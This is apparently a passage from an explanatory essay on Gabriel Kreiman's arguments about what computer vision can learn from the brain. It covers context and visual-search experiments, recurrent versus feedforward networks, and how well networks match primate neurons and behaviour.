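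In *When Pigs Fly* (2021), Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues later tested a second model from Kreiman's laboratory, CRTNet, on the same pictures. CRTNet also takes in the object and the scene separately, but it combines them in feedforward transformer layers, with no loop. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for objects about as wide as a thumb at arm's length. DenseNet, a convolutional network, received almost nothing except the object as input.

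| | Original scene | Different scene that suits the object | Unsuitable scene | Object alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66.8 | 48.6 | 22.3 | 38.9 |
| CATNet (recurrent) | 53.0 | 46.5 | 10.9 | 22.1 |
| CRTNet (feedforward) | 78.4 | 81.4 | 41.2 | 56.7 |
| DenseNet (object only) | 45.4 | 42.3 | 39.7 | 46.4 |

Because people could type any word while the models chose from a fixed list, accuracy is not directly comparable across rows. The pattern within each row is more informative. An unsuitable scene made people, CATNet and CRTNet less accurate than no scene at all, so context can mislead people as well as machines.

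Pasting leaves odd edges and lighting, so Bomatter and colleagues also made 15,773 computer-generated images of household objects. They put mugs in midair and microwaves in bathrooms, and enlarged some objects to as much as four times their normal size. Each change made people less accurate at recognizing the objects, even enlargement, which normally helps.

The researchers then compared how accuracy varied across 12 conditions in people and in each model. The correlation with people was 0.89 for CRTNet and 0.36 for CATNet, so the feedforward model from Kreiman's laboratory followed the human pattern much better than the recurrent one. The two models differ in other ways, including the convolutional networks they start from, so the result does not show that recurrence lowered CATNet's score. The score is also a poor test of how a model uses context, because a version of CRTNet that relied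 on the object alone also reached 0.89. Still, a network does not need recurrent connections for context to help or mislead it roughly as it does people.

### Searching for Waldo

People see a scene differently when they are looking for a particular thing. In *Finding any Waldo with zero-shot invariant and efficient visual search*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2018) tracked the eye movements of 15 people in each of three search tasks. The first task used six objects arranged in a circle, the second used natural scenes, and the third used the crowded drawings of the *Where's Waldo?* books. In the first two tasks, people saw an example of the target beforehand, but the target looked different in the search picture. For example, they might see one sheep and then have to find another sheep, turned to a different angle.

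The team's model runs the target through a convolutional network and stores the responses of a late stage, much as a person keeps the target in mind. It then runs the search picture through the same network and compares the stored target with every location. In simplified form, the score at location *x* is

M(x) = Σ T(k) · F(k, x),

where *T*(*k*) is the strength of feature *k* in the target and *F*(*k*, *x*) is its strength at that location. Suppose the target scores 2 for stripes and 1 for roundness. A location with 3 for stripes and 0 for roundness then gets 6, and one with 0 and 4 gets 4, so the model looks first at the stripes. If the target isn't there, it sets that score to zero and moves to the next highest.

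The model had no training on the targets or on human eye movements. On average, it needed 2.8 fixations for the circle of objects (people needed 2.6), 8.3 for the natural scenes (people needed 6.2) and 29.0 for Waldo (people needed 21.1). Knowledge of the target mattered, because in the natural scenes a model that looked at whatever stood out did worse than random search.

These averages make the model look somewhat better than it is. It never looked at the same place twice, so it always found the target eventually, while people returned to places they had already checked and failed to find Waldo within 20 seconds in 27% of the drawings. The researchers counted a search by either as successful once the gaze landed on the target, even if the person did not notice it. The model reproduces the efficiency of human search better than its details, since it also saw the whole picture equally sharply,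 and in the natural scenes its gaze jumped more than twice as far as people's.

Kreiman and Serre connect the stored target to the prefrontal cortex. In monkeys, some neurons there respond to the target and keep its features in memory during the delay before the search. When experimenters switched off the relevant regions, the monkeys became much worse at finding the target, which is direct evidence for top-down guidance in a brain. In the model, a simple version of this guidance can work with features that a feedforward network learned for another purpose.

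### Turning a loop into a stack

A deep feedforward network can imitate any loop that runs for a fixed number of steps. If a recurrent network applies the same operation *F* five times,

x(t) = F(x(t − 1)), for t = 1 to 5,

an engineer can build five layers that each perform *F* with the same weights. The result is identical. Both Tang and colleagues and Kreiman and Serre accept this point. It means that a network's accuracy alone can never prove that a visual task requires recurrence.

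Kreiman and Serre reply that the loop has practical advantages. It needs fewer neurons and less wiring, which matters for a brain with limited space and energy. It can also stop early on an easy picture and continue on a hard one, whereas the stack has a number of steps fixed in advance.

The best example of recurrent networks' efficiency is Pathfinder, a test of whether a single curve connects two markers. As the curves got longer, feedforward networks needed more layers. A recurrent network with one layer and horizontal connections beat all of them with orders of magnitude fewer weights. In a related test, the markers lay on overlapping letters, and success depended on top-down connections. Both tests use artificial drawings and are especially well suited to spreading signals, but they support the claim that different connections do different jobs.

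Kreiman and Serre also took feedforward networks' difficulty with same-or-different puzzles as a sign that such judgments depend on feedback. But feedforward networks have since learned to solve these puzzles, as the previous section described.

### "Yet"

At the CBMM panel, the Harvard vision scientist Talia Konkle agreed with the list of missing parts, "but I would add yet," she said. Researchers were already building networks with recurrence and long-range feedback, and she thought it was a mistake to be discouraged by the remaining differences. Koch agreed that nobody should be discouraged, but said people should acknowledge the differences because they lead to new research.

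Researchers have since found something like recurrence in networks that weren't designed to have it. Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, studied vision transformers, which pass an image through a series of blocks with separate weights. They trained a replacement with far fewer blocks, each used several times in a row, to reproduce the activity at every layer of the original. For DINOv2, a widely used vision transformer, a replacement with two blocks recovered 96% of the original's ImageNet accuracy, and one with three blocks recovered 98%.

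Jacobs and colleagues also found that the activity for each image moves toward a region typical of its category and tends to return to its course after a small disturbance. Similarly, in Tang and colleagues' model, the representations of partial objects move toward those of whole ones. Training evidently led these stacks to do much of what an unrolled loop would do. That weakens any argument that relies only on a network's wiring diagram, although the replacement still runs for a fixed number of steps.

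Other researchers now build the loop in from the start. *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* (2026) uses one block repeatedly, so the network can take more steps without more weights. *One Block, Multiple Depths* (October 2026) also varies the shared block's behavior by mixing eight sets of weights in proportions that depend on the step. This network nearly matched the accuracy of its teacher, a standard transformer. But according to the same paper, mainstream vision transformers are still stacks of fixed depth. Konkle was right that engineers could add recurrence, but most have not needed it to make networks more capable.

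Transformers supply some of the functions that Kreiman assigned to feedback. Their attention mechanism lets context from across the scene affect each patch within a single forward pass. CRTNet uses this mechanism to select the parts of the surroundings that are relevant to the target object, which is close to what the Waldo model does with its stored target. General vision-language models also have a kind of loop when they write out their reasoning before they answer, since each word they produce becomes part of the input for the next. This lets them take more steps on a harder question.

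Top-down connections in Kreiman's sense are still rare in deep networks. The loops in the new vision transformers send a block's output back into the same block, so they are more like horizontal connections. In many vision-language models, the part that processes the image runs once, unaffected by the question. Later reasoning can use that part's output but cannot change how its early stages respond, whereas feedback in the visual cortex does this within about 60 milliseconds.

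## What Kreiman thinks AI should take from neuroscience

Kreiman doesn't want engineers to copy the brain as closely as possible, despite his complaints about missing feedback and dynamics. "I am not a big fan of what I call 'copying biology,'" he told TechTalks. He thinks artificial units can probably do without a real neuron's 20,000 proteins, its cytoplasm and the complicated shape of its branches. But he also thinks a model built only from studies of behavior would leave out too much.

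### The right amount of detail

In *Introduction to the World of Vision*, the first chapter of his book, Kreiman calls the level between these extremes the "Goldilocks resolution". For circuits in the cortex, he says this is the activity of neurons, millisecond by millisecond. Researchers can measure it with a wire about a twentieth of a millimeter thick, which picks up voltage changes from one or a few nearby neurons. Many noninvasive methods combine the signals of millions of cells, and some average them over many seconds. Kreiman compares this to studying what Parisians think about climate change by adding up all the noise in the city for a week.

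His model of good simplification comes from physics. Before Newton, someone studying how objects move when pushed might have recorded their shape, temperature and material, and even the time of day. Newton's law needs none of these:

F = m · a,

where *F* is the force, *m* the object's mass and *a* its acceleration. Leaving out temperature does no harm, but leaving out mass would make the law useless.

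But a physicist can sort the properties this way only after finding the law. Nobody has such a law for the cortex, so researchers can't use Kreiman's rule to decide which biological details matter. On the 2023 panel at CBMM, Konkle suggested starting from an ability and asking which mechanisms produce it. To explain top-down attention, for example, a model probably needs feedback but may not need much else from biology. Kreiman's chapter is compatible with this approach, since he wants the right level of detail "for each problem".

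As an example of too much detail, Koch told the panel about his colleagues' model of the mouse's primary visual cortex, which includes the known positions and connections of its cells. He said such a model could be ideal for predicting a drug's effect but was too cumbersome for thinking about what the cortex computes.

### What he would add

Kreiman wants networks to have horizontal and top-down connections and to learn more like brains do. He estimates that a two-year-old has had about 10,000 hours of visual experience, mostly without anyone naming what she sees. He also wants units that respond to the timing of their inputs, as neurons do, and models that consider what came before an image and what surrounds an object. He expects the brain's low energy use to matter for hardware that has to work in the real world.

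Kreiman also suggests that AI borrow from the wiring within each area of the cortex. Every area has six sheets of cells, which biologists call layers, whereas a "layer" in a deep network is a stage of processing that corresponds roughly to a whole brain area. Kreiman told TechTalks he had a "hunch" that the circuit formed by the six sheets is "quite crucial". He conceded that nobody knows which parts of it a network needs, and that some may already be present in normalization, an operation that adjusts a unit's response according to the activity of other units. He offered no experiment in which adding the circuit improved a network, so this is one of his more speculative proposals.

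On the panel, he went further and predicted that nothing in the cortex will make sense without the connectome, the full map of connections between neurons. He qualifies this in his chapter, writing that even a complete map of the visual cortex would not immediately reveal what its circuits compute. For decades, biologists have had such a map for a one-millimeter worm with 302 neurons.

Kreiman is willing to leave out senses other than vision for now. He points out that people can follow a Chaplin film without sound and that someone born deaf can see very well.

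Other researchers think AI should learn different things from the brain. Ila Fiete, a neuroscientist at MIT, told the panel that her group grows brain-like structures from simple rules with only three or four adjustable numbers. Changing those numbers turns a layout like a primate's visual system into one more like a mouse's. Adam Marblestone, a former Google DeepMind researcher, differs more from Kreiman. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, he says he thinks the key to the brain's intelligence is its reward functions, the internal signals that guide what it learns, rather than its architecture.

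### Newton and the soccer balls

Researchers who compare networks with brains usually predict a neuron's response as a weighted sum of the responses of the network's units:

r(x) = Σ w(k) · f(k, x),

where *f*(*k*, *x*) is the response of unit *k* to image *x*, and *r*(*x*) is the predicted response of the neuron. They choose the weights *w*(*k*) that work best on one set of images and then test the prediction on others. Nancy Kanwisher, a neuroscientist at MIT, told the panel that a model of this type predicted the average response of the fusiform face area, a region of the human brain that responds strongly to faces. On new images, the correlation with the real response was 0.91. But she worried that the method is "too easy", because a large network offers so many units to combine.

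Kreiman raised a more basic objection, that fitting data, even successfully, does not amount to finding a mechanism. He offered what he called a "wild conjecture" that if Isaac Newton had had neural networks, he might have spent years fitting them to the paths of spinning soccer balls. He would have predicted those paths very well and perhaps never discovered the law of gravitation.

Kanwisher replied that Newton might instead have found that his networks could not predict what would happen next. He would then have had to build more structure into them, and that would have been a discovery too.

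Nobody can test the conjecture, but the two positions are closer than they sound. A program fitted to soccer balls may fail when applied to the moon, while the law of gravitation covers both. In Kanwisher's example, Newton learns something only if he tries his network on cases like the moon, where a good fit to soccer balls no longer helps.

The panel's chair, the MIT neuroscientist James DiCarlo, asked the speakers whether some deep networks are the best current models of the mechanisms primates use to process what they sense. Kanwisher and Konkle said yes. Fiete, Koch and Kreiman said no, although Koch then agreed that the networks are the best models "by some standard". Kanwisher challenged the doubters to name a better model, and Kreiman did not name one.

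Both sides can be right, because the best available model may still be a poor account of the mechanism. Fiete explained that good predictions are weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because any two machines that solve the same task must represent whatever the task depends on, and so will have some similar activity inside. Only similarity beyond that would suggest they work the same way.

Kreiman does not want to give up on networks. "The brain is a neural network," he said, so any theory of vision must eventually map onto neurons and their connections. He therefore predicted, with some hesitation, that neuroscientists would still be using artificial networks in ten years. Fiete had already pointed out that such a prediction is bound to come true if the term covers every possible kind of network. Her point applies to Kreiman's statement, which commits him to explaining vision through circuits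 but doesn't favor any existing network.

He also uses networks to generate hypotheses. His laboratory has trained them on images from an imaginary world where light comes from the side instead of above. This greatly changed how the networks processed images, and Kreiman said researchers could test the resulting predictions on people.

### More accurate, less like a monkey

Kreiman told the panel that current networks show a "major lack of alignment" with data from brains and behavior. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) tested whether this alignment improves as networks become more accurate.

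They first used Brain-Score, a public ranking of how well networks predict brain recordings, including those from monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, near the end of the ventral visual stream. Up to about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, more accurate networks predicted the neurons' responses better, and the best explained about half of the variation. Above 70%, the predictions got worse.

A second set of recordings, made while monkeys looked at different parts of each picture, showed a similar change in trend. Of the hundreds of networks that Linsley and colleagues tested, 111 were about as accurate as people and four were more accurate. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, matched the monkeys' neurons no better than 2019's MobileNetV3.

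The third comparison, with people, used an online game in which players highlighted the parts of a picture that identify the object. The researchers then calculated which parts influenced each network's answer. A network trained to resist adversarial images matched the players best, accounting for about half of the variation in their choices. More accurate networks matched people less well, and some relied on backgrounds or watermarks.

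These results support Kreiman's claim of a poor match, but they do not show that missing biology is the cause. The network at the turning point in the Brain-Score data was recurrent, which fits his view, but one network is weak evidence. Among the more accurate networks, differences in size, training data and the choice between convolutional and transformer designs did not explain why some matched the monkeys better than others. But when the researchers trained networks to use the same parts of a picture as people, the match to monkey neurons improved significantly.

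Linsley and colleagues suspect that a large network with the right training might learn on its own to do what recurrent connections do. They recommend training on lifelike scenes that change over time, which is close to the "visual diet" experiments in Kreiman's laboratory, but they put less weight on wiring than he does.

### Using a network to control a neuron

Prediction scores can also make different networks look alike. Prince, Wang and colleagues note that hundreds of networks predict activity in the later visual areas with correlations within 0.1 of each other. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) explains that networks with equal scores may capture different aspects of a neuron's response, because each prediction combines many units. When each prediction could use only a few units, trained networks were generally easier to distinguish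 from untrained ones.

In an invented example, a neuron responds only to the outline of a face, and in every test photograph the strength of the outline happens to equal the amount of hair. A network that measures outlines and a network that measures hair will then predict the neuron's responses equally well. A new picture with an outline strength of 1 and a hair amount of 3 would distinguish them. The outline network would predict a response of 1 and the hair network a response of 3, and the neuron's response of 1 would show that the outline network is right.

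Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, ran this kind of test on two monkeys. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a version trained to resist adversarial images. After fitting both to the responses to 800 photographs, they found that the two predicted responses to new photographs about equally well. They then used each network to alter ten photographs. In simplified form, the rule was

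x ← x + η · ∂r(x)/∂x,

which changes the pixels in whatever direction raises the predicted response. The method resembles the one that turned corn into a snorkel, except that the target is a neuron's activity instead of a wrong label. Each photograph became a series of 11 pictures that should have made the neuron fire at steadily increasing levels.

The next day, the researchers showed the pictures to the monkey and recorded from five sites. For the robust network's pictures, the correlation between intended and actual firing averaged 0.855, compared with 0.470 for the ordinary network's. In the second monkey, the figures were 0.711 and 0.308. The robust network had mostly changed the contours of faces, while the ordinary one had relied more on textures such as hair and fur.

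The larger study followed in October 2026. Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) reports that leading models seemed to predict neurons equally well but differed in how well they could produce images that control firing. Konkle, who had defended the networks on the CBMM panel, co-wrote it. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* adds that models that failed at control tended to change fine detail, which affected the neurons less. Some of these models could still predict which images from other models would work, so they had evidently captured something about the neurons despite failing at control.

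This strongly supports Kreiman's warning about fitting data. But the network that did well in the 2025 experiment was a feedforward convolutional network, without the dynamics, feedback or six-layer circuit that he considers important. It differed from the weaker network only in its training. The experiment covered a few sites in areas that respond to faces and measured how strongly neurons fired, so it doesn't show how well such a network captures changes in their activity over time.

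Kreiman had already worked with Margaret Livingstone, an author of both studies, on XDream, a method for finding images that excite a neuron without using a model of that neuron. XDream starts with random images, records the neuron's response to each, and recombines those that draw the strongest responses to make the next set. Kreiman reports that the final images excite neurons at least as much as natural photographs do. XDream shows what a neuron responds to, but it does not test whether a network correctly explains why.

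### Whether AI needs neuroscience

In his first chapter, Kreiman writes that understanding how neural circuits produce thought will lead to machines at least as smart as people. He also sees "no reason to reinvent the wheel" when biology has already solved a problem.

Convolutional networks are the best example for Kreiman's view, since their filters and stages are modeled on the visual cortex. He recalled on the panel that when the neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio published an early model of this kind in 1999, probably only about ten neuroscientists in the world worked on neural networks, along with perhaps a couple of hundred people in computer vision.

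Transformers, the networks behind today's general models, are the best example against Kreiman's view. Even Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist who supports brain-inspired AI, called them "almost a counter-example" because they bear very little resemblance to anything he expects to find in the brain (interview in Middlebrooks, 2024, *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI*). The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* notes that they lack internal dynamics and cannot tell time, two gaps Kreiman had pointed out in networks generally. Linsley and colleagues attribute AI's progress almost entirely to larger networks and more data.

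That approach produced the models that now answer open-ended questions about pictures and work out the rules of unfamiliar games, so engineers did not need most of the items on Kreiman's list to reach these abilities. His case is stronger when the aim is to reach them with fewer training images and less energy. If a network needs far more of both than a child does to match her, engineers can still learn from how she does it.

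Neuroscience may also matter more to AI in the future than it has lately. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026) is an interview with David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist who spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs. It says the two fields have followed "divergent paths". According to a caption, AI may help neuroscience in the short term, and neuroscience may still have lessons for AI in the long term. A citation analysis reported in The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026) found a real and growing connection between the fields. Citations show that researchers read each other's work, but they don't show whether brain research has made AI more capable.

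Kreiman's own attempt to build on brain research is Engramme, which works on memory, not vision, so his laboratory's vision experiments and imitation study are not evidence that Engramme's technology works. To support Kreiman's view, Engramme would have to show that a memory system built on findings about the brain does better than a comparable system built without them.

### Rare cases, biased data and unexplained answers

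Kreiman's remarks on trusting deep networks are mostly practical. He wants self-driving cars to be ready for rare events, such as a cow on the highway. He suggests that a network reading medical scans could flag an unusual image and send it to a doctor, since the network may never have trained on that condition.

Rare diseases can also make a useless program look excellent. If one person in 10,000 has a disease, a program that calls everyone healthy is right 99.99% of the time. Kreiman therefore recommends two other measures:

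recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives),

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives).

Recall is the share of sick people the program finds, and here it is zero. A program that labels everyone sick has perfect recall, but its precision is only 1 in 10,000.

A network can perform well on average and still fail for particular groups. Kreiman imagines a network trained on mammograms from white women in their fifties who live in California. He asks whether it would work for women of the same age in Massachusetts or Europe, for African American or Asian women, or for women in their thirties or eighties. He notes that face-identification systems have already done better for some ethnic groups than for others.

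He is less troubled by networks that can't explain their answers. When he gave a captioning program a photograph of a retina, it returned a message that it couldn't really describe the picture but could see "light, sitting, lamp". The picture did contain light, and "light" and "lamp" had probably often appeared together in the program's training data, but Kreiman could not easily tell where "sitting" came from. He acknowledges that many people criticize deep networks for this, but replies that radiologists also explain little about how they reach a diagnosis, and nobody asks them what their neurons were doing. People can offer reasons afterward, but it is hard to know whether those are the real reasons.

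The comparison is fair if an explanation has to describe every step inside the network or the brain, but a partial explanation can still be valuable. The maps that Linsley and colleagues made do not explain how a network works, but they can show that it relies on a watermark. A hospital would want to know that before using the network, even if its radiologists explain little about their own decisions. Researchers can also inspect and alter every connection in a network, which they cannot do in a radiologist's brain.

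Kreiman discusses social effects only briefly. He writes that cameras able to recognize people have made George Orwell's Big Brother "technically feasible" and that it may soon be hard to walk down a street unrecognized. He mentions the privacy debate without taking a side, and says the same technology can be used to find missing people. In the first chapter, he writes that the prospect of machines passing limited versions of his Turing test for vision is exciting and "perhaps also a little bit scary". In these two chapters, the TechTalks interview and the CBMM panel, he takes no position on the risks of advanced AI or how governments should regulate it.
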